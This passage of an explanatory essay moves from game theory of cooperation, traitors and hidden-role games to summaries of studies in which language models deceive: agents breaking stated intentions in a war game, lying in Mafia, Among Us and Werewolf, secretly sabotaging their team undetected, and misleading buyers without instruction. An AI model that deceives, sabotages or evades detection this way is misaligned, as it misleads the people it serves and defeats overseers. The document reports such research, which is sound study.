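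A player can't know the other's card in advance, so the automaton has to store it. For a card of ten rounds, this takes at least 1,024 states, one for each possible card. If the cards are long enough, an automaton that stores them has too few states left for a planned defection at the end.

Neyman shows that if both automata can have a number of states exponential in the number of rounds, the equilibria are the same as without any restriction, so both players defect. Under his more general theorem, cooperation is possible as long as the smaller automaton stays below exponential size. Limiting one player's memory is therefore enough, though permanent defection remains an equilibrium.

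This kind of cooperation is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that it depends on a pattern so complicated that the automaton needs all its capacity to follow it, and that noise would make the pattern collapse. Misreading a single move in a business card would be enough to cause this collapse.

### Replying to an opponent who might be one of several automata

Finding the best reply to one known automaton is easy. Ada can draw a diagram of its states, with arrows for the effects of her actions, and look for the cycle with the highest average payoff. A reduction from 3-SAT shows that the problem is much harder if she knows only that her opponent is one of several automata.

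Given a puzzle with $n$ switches and $m$ rules, we can build one automaton for each rule. Ada faces one of the $m$ automata at random. All of them defect for the first $n$ rounds, so she can't tell them apart. Her action in round $i$ sets switch $i$, with cooperation meaning "on". After round $n$, the automaton cooperates forever if she has satisfied its rule and defects forever if she hasn't. Each automaton needs only about $2n$ states, because it only has to track the round and whether Ada has satisfied the rule yet.

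From then on, Ada's best action is always to defect. She gets 5 per round from an automaton whose rule she obeyed and 1 from any other, so her long-run average is

$$1+4\times\text{(the share of rules she obeyed)}.$$

She can average 5 only by solving the whole puzzle, so finding her best reply is NP-hard. But if every rule names three different switches, she can still average 4.5 by choosing positions at random, which obeys seven eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad's theorem about 3-SAT implies that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed amount more than 4.5, even when 5 is possible.

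Ada might experiment to find out which automaton she faces, but a single defection could set off a trigger strategy and ruin the rest of the game. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call such strategies vengeful and introduce a "grace period" to deal with them.

### Refusals that look like accidents

So far we have assumed, as Halpern and colleagues do, that every player sees exactly what the others did. Suppose instead that each postman's cooperation looks like a refusal one time in a hundred, perhaps because a bundle of letters falls off the cart. If both use the trigger strategy, cooperation lasts only about 50 nights on average, even though neither meant to defect.

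Tit-for-tat doesn't end cooperation permanently, but one mistake can leave the players taking turns defecting. If Ben wrongly believes that Ada defected, he defects the next night, she copies him the night after, and they keep alternating. Each then averages 2.5 per night instead of 3, until another mistake changes the pattern.

A shorter punishment does less damage. Without mistakes, two nights of mutual defection are enough to deter Ada if

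$$\delta+\delta^2\ge 1,$$

which requires a discount factor of about 0.62 instead of 0.5. With mistakes at the same rate as before, the postmen would average about 2.92 units a night. But this works only if both of them notice each mistake. If only Ben thinks Ada refused, she doesn't know that a punishment has begun, and she will see his defections as an unprovoked offence.

Ben could also wait for more evidence. Suppose he tolerates up to three apparent refusals in 100 nights. If Ada is honest, he will wrongly accuse her less than 2% of the time. If she deliberately refuses on a random 5% of nights, he will catch her about 85% of the time. But if she refuses on only 1% of nights, he will miss it about 86% of the time. More computing power wouldn't help him, because an occasional refusal looks the same as an accident. He would have to observe more nights, and Ada would keep her gains in the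 meantime.

### Language models with a shared biosphere

Researchers have begun to test whether language models cooperate in commons games, where players share a resource that they can collectively use up. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which talking to one another helped models avoid overusing a shared resource. It also cites a 2025 finding by Ren and colleagues that reputation systems can reduce such overuse. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues add war to their own game and compare what agents announce with what they do.

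Twenty agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, play for up to 40 rounds on a random network in which each has about five neighbours. Each agent starts with 5 blocks of polluting industry, 10 of green industry and 5 of military force. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as does any military force beyond what an agent's green industry can offset. If the biosphere runs out, everybody loses. An agent can attack a neighbour that has less military force and take some of its industry. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere.

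In some runs, agents could tell their neighbours whom they intended to attack in the next round, if anyone. An agent could break its word by naming a target and then attacking someone else or nobody, or by promising peace and then attacking. Bhandary and colleagues also varied whether the instructions explicitly allowed lying, and whether agents could see how often each neighbour had kept its word.

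They first ran 96 combinations of settings, once each. When agents couldn't see their neighbours' resources, 39 of 48 runs ended with almost all agents extinct, and only 3.5% of the biosphere was left on average. When agents could see them, attacks nearly tripled, but 22.6% of the biosphere remained. On average, 55% of agents survived in both cases.

In the main experiment, agents could see their neighbours' resources and the biosphere started out large. Allowing declarations cut the share of runs that ended in extinction from 40% to 7%, but attacks rose from 303 to 334 per run and the share of individual agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. More of the biosphere lasted partly because more agents died.

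Among the runs with declarations, the results were:

| Explicit permission to lie | Record of neighbours' honesty | Biosphere left | Agents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 40% | 26% |
| Yes | No | 46% | 40% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 32% |
| Yes | Yes | 61% | 47% |

These biosphere figures average about 50%, but Bhandary and colleagues report 42.3% for all runs with declarations combined, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

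No run ended in extinction with a record of honesty, compared with 13% of runs without one. This fits the idea that players cooperate more when others can see and remember what they did, but the record barely changed the number of attacks. It seems instead to have led the agents to take better care of the biosphere. In a separate test, agents that could see how much of the biosphere was left used it up more slowly and lied less.

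Agents made false declarations even when nobody had told them they could lie. Explicit permission to lie mainly increased bluffing and diversion, and increased direct backstabbing much less. Runs with permission also had slightly more attacks, about 345 per run compared with 312 to 321.

However, a false declaration isn't necessarily a lie, because an agent sees its neighbours' latest resources and declarations before it acts and may change its mind. Bhandary and colleagues compared declarations with actions to avoid relying on the models' stated reasoning. This method makes broken promises easy to count, but it can't show whether an agent planned to break its word or later found a better target.

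## Teams with hidden saboteurs

The postmen in the repeated game could keep each other cooperating because each knew what the others wanted. A team has a harder task if some of its members secretly want it to fail, as when one of the two guards worked for the raider. Such a saboteur can pass on false reports, refuse to do his part at a critical moment, or behave loyally as long as it suits him. The loyal members must agree on a plan without knowing whose messages to believe.

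### Three generals and a traitor

Hidden saboteurs can make it impossible for a team to agree on even one yes-or-no decision. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) studies how computer systems can keep working when a faulty component sends conflicting information to different parts. It describes generals camped around a city who communicate only by messenger. A commander orders her lieutenants to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what she ordered.

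Suppose Ada is the commander, and Ben and Cal are her lieutenants. Ada tells Ben to attack, but Cal tells him that she ordered a retreat. If Cal is the traitor, Ben must attack, because his loyal commander told him to. But Ada may be the traitor, and have given the two lieutenants different orders. Ben receives the same messages either way, so he must attack in both cases. If Ada is the traitor, Cal is in the same position as Ben. She told him to retreat and Ben reports an order to attack, so Cal must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things. More computing power wouldn't help them, because the messages don't contain the information they need.

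Coping with $m$ traitors takes at least $3m+1$ generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. If six generals could cope with two traitors, for example, three generals could each play the parts of two of the six. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the three could cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues also show that agreeing on an attack time to within ten minutes is no easier than agreeing on an exact time.

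A commander and three lieutenants can agree on a plan even if one of the four is a traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he knows about. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three orders each loyal lieutenant knows about are correct, so he does what she ordered. If she is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three orders, so they reach the same decision. However, a lieutenant who is ordered to attack, and hears that one of the others was ordered to attack and the other to retreat, can't tell whether the traitor is the commander or the lieutenant who reported the retreat.

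With more traitors, the lieutenants must also pass on reports of reports. The method takes 9 messages for four generals and one traitor, 156 for seven generals and two traitors, and 3,609 for ten generals and three traitors.

Signatures remove the one-third limit. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, Cal can't invent an order to retreat. If Ada signs two contradictory orders, Ben and Cal can show them to each other, and both then retreat by default. Lamport and colleagues prove that signed messages solve the problem for any number of generals and traitors. Digital signatures usually depend on a problem that a forger can't solve in reasonable time, so computational hardness protects the loyal generals here.

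### How large a mafia has to be

In the party game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, the loyal players must get rid of the traitors, whereas the generals only had to agree with one another. Some players secretly belong to the mafia and know who the other members are. The rest, the citizens, know only their own role. Each day all the players vote to eliminate someone and then learn which side that person was on. Each night the mafia eliminates a citizen. The game continues until only one side is left.

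Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, found that citizens with no other source of information do best by eliminating players at random, because the mafia can imitate whatever the citizens do until it has a majority. To pick a player, everyone announces a number at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players determines whom they must all vote for. The result is random as long as at least one citizen chooses a number at random.

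Let $M$ be the size of the mafia and $R$ the total number of players. After a day and a night, the expected value of $M(M-1)/R$ is

$$\frac{M}{R}\cdot\frac{(M-1)(M-2)}{R-2}+\frac{R-M}{R}\cdot\frac{M(M-1)}{R-2}=\frac{M(M-1)}{R},$$

so on average this number doesn't change. If $M$ is far below $\sqrt R$, it starts close to zero. It would have to rise a long way for two or more mafiosi to reach the last few rounds, which is unlikely. A single mafioso among many citizens also rarely survives. With a similar argument, Braverman and colleagues show that the mafia almost always wins if $M$ is far above $\sqrt R$. In their simulations, the two sides had equal chances when $M$ was about $0.643\sqrt R$. Among 10,000 players, that is only 64 mafiosi.

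*A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proves the conjecture that if uninformed players act in only a fraction $\alpha$ of the rounds, the two sides are evenly matched when there are about $R^\alpha$ informed opponents.

Wang (2024) points out in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* that the mafia can do slightly better than Braverman and colleagues thought. Suppose two mafiosi and two citizens are left when a vote begins. If the random number picks a mafioso, the mafia can break the agreement and vote for a citizen, which ties the vote and leaves the outcome to a random draw. This raises the mafia's chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8. The trick works only when the two sides are the same size, and it can at most halve the citizens' chance of winning, so the square-root result still holds.

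A single detective changes the balance much more. Each night, the detective secretly learns which side one player is on. The mafia then needs a fixed share of all the players, rather than a multiple of $\sqrt R$, to have a reasonable chance of winning. Finding citizens helps the detective more than finding mafiosi, because he would probably find only about half the mafiosi before he died, and the rest could still win. He sends an encrypted list of the citizens he has found to everyone on it, then asks the players to eliminate him. His death reveals his role, which proves that the list is genuine. The listed citizens can then coordinate their votes in secret, as the mafia does.

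### Splitting each player in two

*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of games with hidden saboteurs. At the start, players are randomly assigned to a loyal team or a team of saboteurs. The saboteurs know who is on which team, but the loyal players generally don't. Whatever one team gains, the other loses. The theory also covers computer networks in which an attacker controls some of the machines, and a chess player with two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

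A Nash equilibrium is too weak a standard for a team, because it requires only that no player can improve the result alone. If two teammates get 1 when both go left, 2 when both go right and nothing otherwise, going left together is an equilibrium even though going right together is better. When teams are known in advance, as in the games that *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) analyses, researchers often let teammates secretly pick a joint plan at random before play begins. Players can't do this if they don't yet know who their teammates are.

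Carminati and colleagues therefore replace each player with two players, one on each team. For a player called Ada, loyal Ada chooses the moves if chance puts her on the loyal team, and disloyal Ada chooses them otherwise. This makes the game an ordinary one between two known teams. The other players see only that Ada moved or sent a message, so the loyal players still don't know which Ada they are dealing with.

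In the uncoordinated version, the saboteurs remain separate players. In the coordinated version, a single adversary sees everything that any of them sees and chooses all their actions. The coordinated version is the natural model for a hacker who controls several machines.

If $x$ is the loyal selves' strategies, $y$ the saboteurs', and $u$ the loyal team's expected payoff, the value of the game is

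$$\max_x\min_y u(x,y).$$

The loyal team commits to a strategy first, and the saboteurs choose their best response to it. The loyal team also decides how many rounds of messages players may exchange between moves and how many different messages they can choose from. A hidden-role equilibrium is a loyal strategy that guarantees the highest payoff the team can secure under these rules, or comes within a chosen error of it.

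The order of commitment is essential here, although it makes no difference in a two-player zero-sum game if both players can randomise. If the saboteurs committed first, the loyal selves could include a long random password in their plan and all announce it at the same moment. The saboteurs wouldn't know the password, so they would immediately reveal their roles.

### From a trusted mediator to secure computation

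Carminati and colleagues prove that the value can be computed in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed, each pair has a private channel, fewer than half the players are saboteurs, and the saboteurs are coordinated. Everyone can see who sends private messages to whom, but only the recipient can read them.

The method starts with an imaginary mediator whom everyone knows to be loyal. At each step, the loyal players privately tell the mediator what they have observed, the mediator recommends an action to every player, and the loyal players follow the recommendations. The team loses nothing by restricting itself to this routine. If it had a better plan that involved long conversations, the mediator could simulate a loyal version of each player, let these versions talk to one another, and recommend the actions they chose. Anything a saboteur could achieve against this mediator, he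 could also have achieved in the real conversations.

The saboteurs also have a limited choice of lies, because a report that no loyal player could have sent would give them away. The game therefore reduces to a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and the adversary. At each step:

1. The adversary chooses what the saboteurs report.
2. The mediator recommends an action to every player.
3. The adversary chooses what the saboteurs actually do.

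If the original game has $H$ possible positions and at most $k$ saboteurs, the new game has at most $H^{k+1}$ positions. With 1,000 positions and two saboteurs, the limit is a billion. A linear program solves the new game in time polynomial in its size, so the method takes polynomial time when $k$ is fixed.

Real teams have no such mediator, but they can do the mediator's work themselves through secure multi-party computation, which lets players calculate something from their private information while each learns only their own part of the answer. It relies on splitting a secret into shares. Suppose there are five players, up to two of them saboteurs. To hide a number, someone draws a random parabola whose height at zero is that number and tells each player its height at a different nonzero point. Any three players can reconstruct the parabola, but two can't, because for every possible secret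 there is a parabola through both their points.

Players can also calculate with hidden numbers. Each player adds his shares of two numbers to get a share of their sum. Multiplication requires extra messages. Together, these two operations are enough for any calculation. Additional checks let the players recognise shares that a saboteur has altered.

At each step of the game, the players enter their observations and their shares of the mediator's memory into the calculation, which gives each of them a recommended action and a new share. Nobody holds the whole memory, so the saboteurs learn no more than they would from a real mediator. The chance that they can disrupt the calculation or extract a secret falls exponentially as the players exchange longer messages, even if the saboteurs have unlimited computing power. The punishers in the repeated game, by contrast, relied on codes that a powerful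 enough computer could break.

The loyal players must be a majority, because saboteurs who made up half the team could prevent the others from recovering the shared memory. A one-third limit also applies here, much as it does for the generals. Carminati and colleagues note that the method works without a public broadcast channel if fewer than a third of the players are saboteurs. With a third or more, the players need a channel on which everyone hears the same message, because a saboteur could otherwise tell different players different things.

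### Matching pennies with one saboteur

A small game shows how valuable private channels can be. Five players each choose 0 or 1 at the same time, and one of them, picked at random, is a saboteur. The loyal team wins only if all five choices match.

If everyone chooses at random, all five match with probability $2/32=1/16$. Public discussion doesn't help, because the saboteur hears it too. Given what everyone has said, let $p_i$ be the probability that loyal player $i$ chooses 1. The probability that all four loyal players choose 1, multiplied by the probability that they all choose 0, is

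$$\prod_{i=1}^4p_i(1-p_i)\le\frac1{4^4}=\frac1{256}.$$

At least one of the two probabilities is therefore at most 1/16. The saboteur picks the less likely number, so the loyal team can win at most 1/16 of the time.

With private channels, the players can simulate a mediator who chooses at random from 12 lists of recommendations. In two of the lists all five numbers match, and in the other ten exactly one number differs from the rest. Suppose the mediator tells the saboteur to choose 0. He knows that one of six equally likely things has happened:

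| The other four players' recommendations | Number of lists | What the saboteur needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 1 | Choose 1 |
| All 1 | 1 | Choose 0 |
| One 1 and three 0s | 4 | Nothing, because the team has already lost |

Whichever number the saboteur chooses, he fails to stop the team in exactly one of the six cases, so the team wins with probability 1/6. The loyal team can't do better if the saboteur follows his recommendation with probability 1/6 and otherwise does the opposite. A list of matching numbers then succeeds with probability 1/6. A list with one number that differs from the rest succeeds only if that number belongs to the saboteur and he changes it, which has probability $\frac15\times\frac56=\frac16$.

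Timing also matters. Suppose the players choose in secret, one after another, and can talk publicly between choices. After the first player has chosen, the second can announce a number for all the others to copy. If the first player is the saboteur, he has already chosen and matches the others half the time. The team therefore wins with probability at least 1/10, even without private channels.

### When a condition fails

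The fast method no longer works if the players lack private channels or the saboteurs can't coordinate. Carminati and colleagues give these results for a fixed number of players:

| Saboteurs | No messages | Public messages only | Private messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated, fewer than half | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Coordinated, any number | NP-complete | NP-hard | Open |
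| Uncoordinated | Complete for the second level | Hard for the second level | coNP-hard |

The "second level" is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Most of these problems remain hard even if the saboteurs are a minority, and even if a small error in the value is allowed. *Efficient Learning in Team Games* (Carminati, 2025) still lists the case with private channels and no loyal majority as open.

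The proof for public messages uses a game with only three players, all of whom know who the saboteur is. Each of the two loyal players sees a random town on a map and chooses red or blue. They score if a road connects their towns and their colours differ, but they lose heavily if they have the same town and choose different colours. The saboteur wins a large prize for guessing both towns, so the loyal players would lose more than they gain by sending any useful message. Their best strategy is to agree in advance on a colour for every town, with as many roads as possible joining red towns to blue ones. Finding such a colouring is a well-known NP-hard problem.

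The problem remains hard even when the saboteurs are weakened by being unable to coordinate, because the loyal team has to predict how well they will do, and they may face a hard puzzle of their own. In one construction, one saboteur sees a randomly chosen rule of a 3-SAT puzzle and names a switch in that rule. His partner learns only which switch he named and chooses its position. They win if the position obeys the rule. The loyal team allows no messages, so the saboteurs' best chance of winning is the largest share of the rules that a single setting of the switches can obey. The loyal team can't know whether the saboteurs can always win without knowing whether the puzzle has a solution.

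In a second construction, loyal players can create this difficulty themselves. The saboteurs start with the same information, but a mediator sends them different private messages. They can't compare these messages safely, because everyone can see who writes to whom, and only the mediator is supposed to write.

### Cards that reveal the saboteur

Information that looks irrelevant can help the loyal team. In another example from Carminati and colleagues, three players each receive a card, two marked "loyal" and one marked "saboteur". The players talk in public and then vote for a winner. If one player gets a majority, that player's team wins. Otherwise, the saboteur wins.

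If the loyal cards are identical, the saboteur can act exactly like a loyal player. The others can do no better than elect someone at random, so they win with probability 2/3.

Now suppose that one loyal card is red and the other blue. The loyal team always wins if both loyal players announce their colour and the group elects whoever names a colour that nobody else has named. If the saboteur says "red", only the loyal player with the blue card has said "blue", so that player is elected. If he says "blue", the loyal player with the red card is elected. If he names neither colour, he exposes himself, and the loyal players can elect either of themselves.

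The colours don't affect anyone's payoff or powers, but each loyal player can use their own colour to infer something about the other's card. The saboteur doesn't know which loyal player has which colour, so he can't avoid repeating one of them.

### The price of hidden roles

Carminati and colleagues measure how much the loyal team loses by not knowing who its members are. Their measure, the price of hidden roles, is the team's value when roles are public divided by its value when they are hidden. In games that a loyal majority would be certain to win if everyone knew the roles, the highest possible price is $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely division into teams.

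The price can't be higher, because the loyal players can act as if the most likely division were the true one. They then win at least whenever they are right, which has probability $p$. Carminati and colleagues show that it can be that high with a game in which every player names the members of both teams, and the loyal team wins only if all its members are right. In this game, even a trusted mediator could do no better than guess the most likely division.

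Five players can include ten possible pairs of saboteurs, so the highest possible price is 10 if all pairs are equally likely. With one saboteur, it is 5.

### Exact solutions of Avalon

The theory can also solve a game that people play for fun. In Avalon, a group of five or six includes two saboteurs. A leader proposes a few players for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. Any saboteur on the mission can secretly make it fail. The loyal team needs three successful missions out of five. Groups can also add special roles:

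- Merlin is loyal and knows who the saboteurs are, but the saboteurs win if they correctly guess who Merlin is at the end.
- Mordred is a saboteur whom Merlin can't see.
- Percival is loyal and knows that two particular players are Merlin and the saboteur Morgana, but not which is which.

Five-player Avalon has at least $10^{56}$ information sets, meaning situations that a player can tell apart, which is more than any computer could list. Because private channels let the players simulate a mediator, Carminati and colleagues could shrink the game without changing its value. Loyal players are a majority, so the mediator can choose every mission and have them approve it, and the program can ignore proposals and votes. The mediator also never needs to send a group known to contain a saboteur. With five players, the program can treat both two-person missions as automatic successes. The reduced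 versions they solved had between about 5,900 and 180 million possible endings.

These steps also show that the saboteurs' lack of coordination doesn't matter in the solved versions. Both saboteurs know each other's roles and all useful information about missions is public, so they have nothing to tell each other.

The loyal team wins with these probabilities:

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
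|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Merlin and Mordred | 0.410 | 0.525 |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 0.558 | Too large to solve |

In the five-player game without special roles, the loyal team needs one of the three three-person missions to succeed. Only one of the ten possible groups of three contains no saboteur, so at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 3/10. The price of hidden roles in this version is $3\frac13$, well below the maximum of 10.

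When Merlin is the only special role, the loyal team can always complete three missions without revealing anything about Merlin's identity. The saboteurs have to guess among three loyal players, or four in a six-player game, so the loyal team wins with probability 2/3 or 3/4. With Mordred added to the five-player game, the loyal team completes three missions only 67% of the time, and the saboteurs identify Merlin in 39% of those games. Adding Percival and Morgana raises the completion rate to 90% and leaves the saboteurs' guesses about as accurate as before.

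With two Mordreds, Merlin can't see either saboteur and so knows nothing useful. The loyal team still wins with probability 5/18, or about 0.278, because the role itself helps identify a loyal player, much as the coloured cards did. Without that help, the team would win with probability 0.2, since it would complete the missions with probability 3/10, as it does without special roles, and the saboteurs would then guess Merlin correctly one time in three.

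Suppose only Ada tells the mediator that she is Merlin. The mediator names the other players B, C, D and E at random and sends Ada with B and C, then Ada with B and D, then Ada with B and E, until a mission succeeds. If Ada is loyal, there are six possible loyal groups, and each attempt has a 1/6 chance of being the right one. If the first mission succeeds, the saboteurs have three equally likely candidates for Merlin. If a later one succeeds, they know that Merlin is Ada or B. The loyal team therefore wins with probability

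$$\frac16\times\frac23+\frac13\times\frac12=\frac5{18}.$$

A saboteur can also claim to be Merlin, but the mediator has a strategy for that case that does at least as well.

In *Solving avalon with whispering*, Christiano (2018) had already worked out the values by hand for games with no special roles and with Merlin alone, and the computed values match his. Most of the other solutions are too complicated to describe simply. For example, the exact five-player value with Merlin and Mordred is 731/1782. Carminati and colleagues found a good approximate strategy for their largest game in less than ten minutes, but exact solutions took hours or tens of hours on a machine with 64 processors.

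All these values depend on private channels, and the optimal messages look more like coded numbers than the conversations people and language models have in such games. Players around a table usually have to talk in public. Carminati and colleagues don't know whether any algorithm can compute the value of a hidden-role game in finite time when all messages are public, because they know of no limit on how long a useful conversation might be.

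Programs can still play well without an exact solution. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) describes DeepRole, a program that learned five-player Avalon by combining logical deduction with neural networks that estimate each side's chance of winning. In online games with people, it did better than human players both as a teammate and as an opponent.

Other researchers try to identify the saboteurs from records of play. *CSP4SDG* (2025) turns events in Avalon and Mafia into constraints that any correct assignment of roles must satisfy. For example, anyone the mafia eliminates at night must have been a citizen. Such evidence rules out some assignments, but it can't expose a saboteur who has so far done only what a loyal player could have done.

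## Language models that lie and accuse in games

Researchers also use hidden-role games to measure how well language models lie and how well they catch liars. A transcript records what a player said, but not always whether it was false or whether the player meant to mislead. Researchers decide what counts as a lie differently in each experiment, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

### Model mafiosi and human ones

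In *Hidden in Plain Text* (January 2026), Kao, Vats and Davis compared 35 games of Mafia between language models with 28 games between people. Each game between models had ten players, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two of the ten were mafiosi. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4-Turbo, read each transcript up to a given day in the game, without seeing the roles of eliminated players, and named two suspects.

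| | Model games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Detector named at least one mafioso | 52.3% | 58.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 37.8% | 40.3% |
| Detector named both | 8.1% | 12.6% |
| Expected from guessing | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people in this setting, but the evidence is weak. They tested each game once for every day it lasted, which gave 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones. Even if all the transcripts were independent, the six-point gap in the first row would be smaller than its standard error of about seven points. By the fourth day the order had reversed, with 78% for models and 62.5% for people, though only 17 games lasted that long.

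The transcripts also differ in style. The models' messages averaged 110 words and the people's six, so GPT-4-Turbo may have found one kind harder to read. Kao and colleagues reply that its accuracy rose as it read more days of the game, which suggests that length didn't overwhelm it, but style could still have affected its accuracy. They also count everything a mafioso says as a lie, including true remarks about who voted for whom.

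### Vague answers in Among Us

In Among Us, crewmates carry out tasks while hidden impostors kill them one by one. When someone finds a body, the survivors talk and vote on whom to eject. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games with four to eight players, all using Meta's Llama 3.2. They then used Google's Gemini to label 34,882 utterances by function and by form of deception, if any.

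About 98% of the utterances were directives, such as suggestions to check a room together. Factual claims, including denials and explanations, made up 1.7% of what impostors said, compared with 0.5% for crewmates.

Equivocation, vague language that misleads without being strictly false, made up 91.2% of the deceptive utterances. Another 2.2% were falsehoods, and 0.7% concealed a relevant fact. The rest were missing or impossible to classify. No form of deception predicted who won. Games with more ejections had more equivocation, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. But those games probably also had more meetings, and so more talk of every kind.

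The labels are the main weakness. A model that has lost track of the game will also answer vaguely, which is hard to distinguish from evasion. Two people who labelled a sample of 50 utterances for deception agreed on only 73%. Milkowski and Weninger suspect that safety training discourages false statements but still allows vague ones. They couldn't check this because they tested only one model.

### Asking the speakers whether they lied

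*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, December 2025) studies deception in a version of Werewolf with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who learns one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player each night. After every statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive, and the other players judge it too. The paper reports results from 100 games but doesn't name the models.

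The paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and describes werewolves as deceptive in 31% of their turns, while the results section analyses 324 statements, 69.4% of which the speakers themselves labelled deceptive. Werewolves labelled 76% of their own statements deceptive, and villagers 71%. Villagers have little reason to lie, so the label seems to cover ordinary caution as well.

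The other players judged 52% of statements correctly. When they called a statement deceptive, they were right 72% of the time, but they would have been right 69% of the time by calling every statement deceptive. They flagged 51% of the honest statements and only 40% of the fabrications, although Agarwal and colleagues write that fabrications were easier to catch. As the games went on, though, the players' average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62%, while their suspicion of villagers stayed at about 45%.

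### Players with a secret goal

Players of Werewolf expect the werewolves to lie. In *Even More Deception* (July 2026), Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues studied a less expected kind of deceiver. They changed one player's goal, telling it either to care only about surviving or to make its own team lose. The players used Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B or GPT-5 mini, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal.

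In ordinary games, the villagers' team won 71% of the time. One selfish player on that team lowered its win rate by about 14 percentage points on average, though few of the individual drops were statistically significant. Selfish doctors did the most damage, by refusing to do their part. With Qwen, they protected themselves 38% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary doctors. Among saboteurs, seers were the most harmful because the others trusted their information, and in the worst case one lowered the team's win rate by 57 points.

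Fauchard and colleagues converted the players' private reasoning and public statements into lists of numbers that represent meaning, without labeling any statements as lies. The private reasoning formed separate groups for each goal, but the public statements largely overlapped. Twice a day, the researchers asked the other players whether anyone had a hidden goal of this kind. For every model, role and goal, those players answered "no" more than 90% of the time.

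The seers' public statements did contain clues, however. Ordinary seers revealed their role or an investigation in 53% of their statements, selfish seers in 37% and disloyal ones in 45%. These figures are rough, because Fauchard and colleagues obtained them by searching for typical phrases. A player could easily miss such a difference in a single game, but it might be noticeable in records of many games.

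### Lying without an instruction

The rules of Werewolf allow a werewolf to deny being one, so a model's denial in the game is weak evidence of how honest it would be elsewhere. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama 3.1, in four kinds of conversation: persuading a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity and bargaining over a set of items. In the default condition, where the models were not told to deceive, a language model acting as judge rated about 26% of their turns as deceptive.

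They had a motive, because they had something to sell or a listener to persuade. The gpt-5-mini agents in the biosphere game also had a motive, and they broke declarations without being told to.

Abdulhai and colleagues also introduced a measure called belief misalignment, which tracks whether the listener ends up further from the truth. Let $\phi_i$ be 1 if fact $i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let $b_i$ be the probability the listener gives it. If the speaker sends $n$ messages, the score before rescaling is

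$$\frac1n\left(\sum_i\left|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{after}}\right|-\sum_i\left|\phi_i-b_i^{\text{before}}\right|\right).$$

Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer initially thinks each is 50% likely. If the seller claims there is a garage and the buyer believes it, the buyer's total error rises from 1 to 1.5 and the score is 0.5. If the seller also mentions the garden in the same message, the error returns to 1 and the score is 0. True statements can therefore cancel out a lie in the score. A seller who says nothing about a leaking roof also scores 0 for the omission if the buyer's beliefs about the roof don't change.

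Despite these gaps, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of 60 dialogues, higher than four other measures. The ordinary training that makes models follow instructions and satisfy human raters had mixed effects on belief misalignment. For Llama 3.1 70B, it lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition task but raised it from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house task, where misleading the buyer could help the seller.

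### Training a seller to mislead less

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the house task. Their most effective method was reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for low belief misalignment over the whole conversation rather than in each sentence.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
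| Trained to imitate selected dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the deception score by more than three quarters compared with the standard model. It also lowered the task reward by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues write that it didn't significantly sacrifice performance. Training on selected dialogues halved the standard model's deception score with almost no loss of task reward, so a seller can apparently avoid much of this deception without losing business.

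These scores may overstate the improvement because belief misalignment was both the training target and the final test, and a language model estimated it each time. The listener also had no reason to suspect the seller, so the training may not carry over to a buyer who asks hard questions. Abdulhai and colleagues did not show that a model trained to sell houses honestly would be more honest in other tasks.

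### Offers that are too good to be true

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the game to study the detection of human lies. Its data came from 12 games in which players had marked their own messages as true or false, so the labels reflect what the senders knew.

In one of their examples, Austria asks Italy to help defend Serbia and promises to stay put, but actually plans to seize Trieste from Italy. The detector translates the message into moves and uses Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, to estimate each player's prospects after different combinations of moves. It calculates three quantities:

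- the bait, which is what Italy would gain by agreeing if Austria kept its word;
- the switch, which is what Italy would lose if it agreed and Austria attacked;
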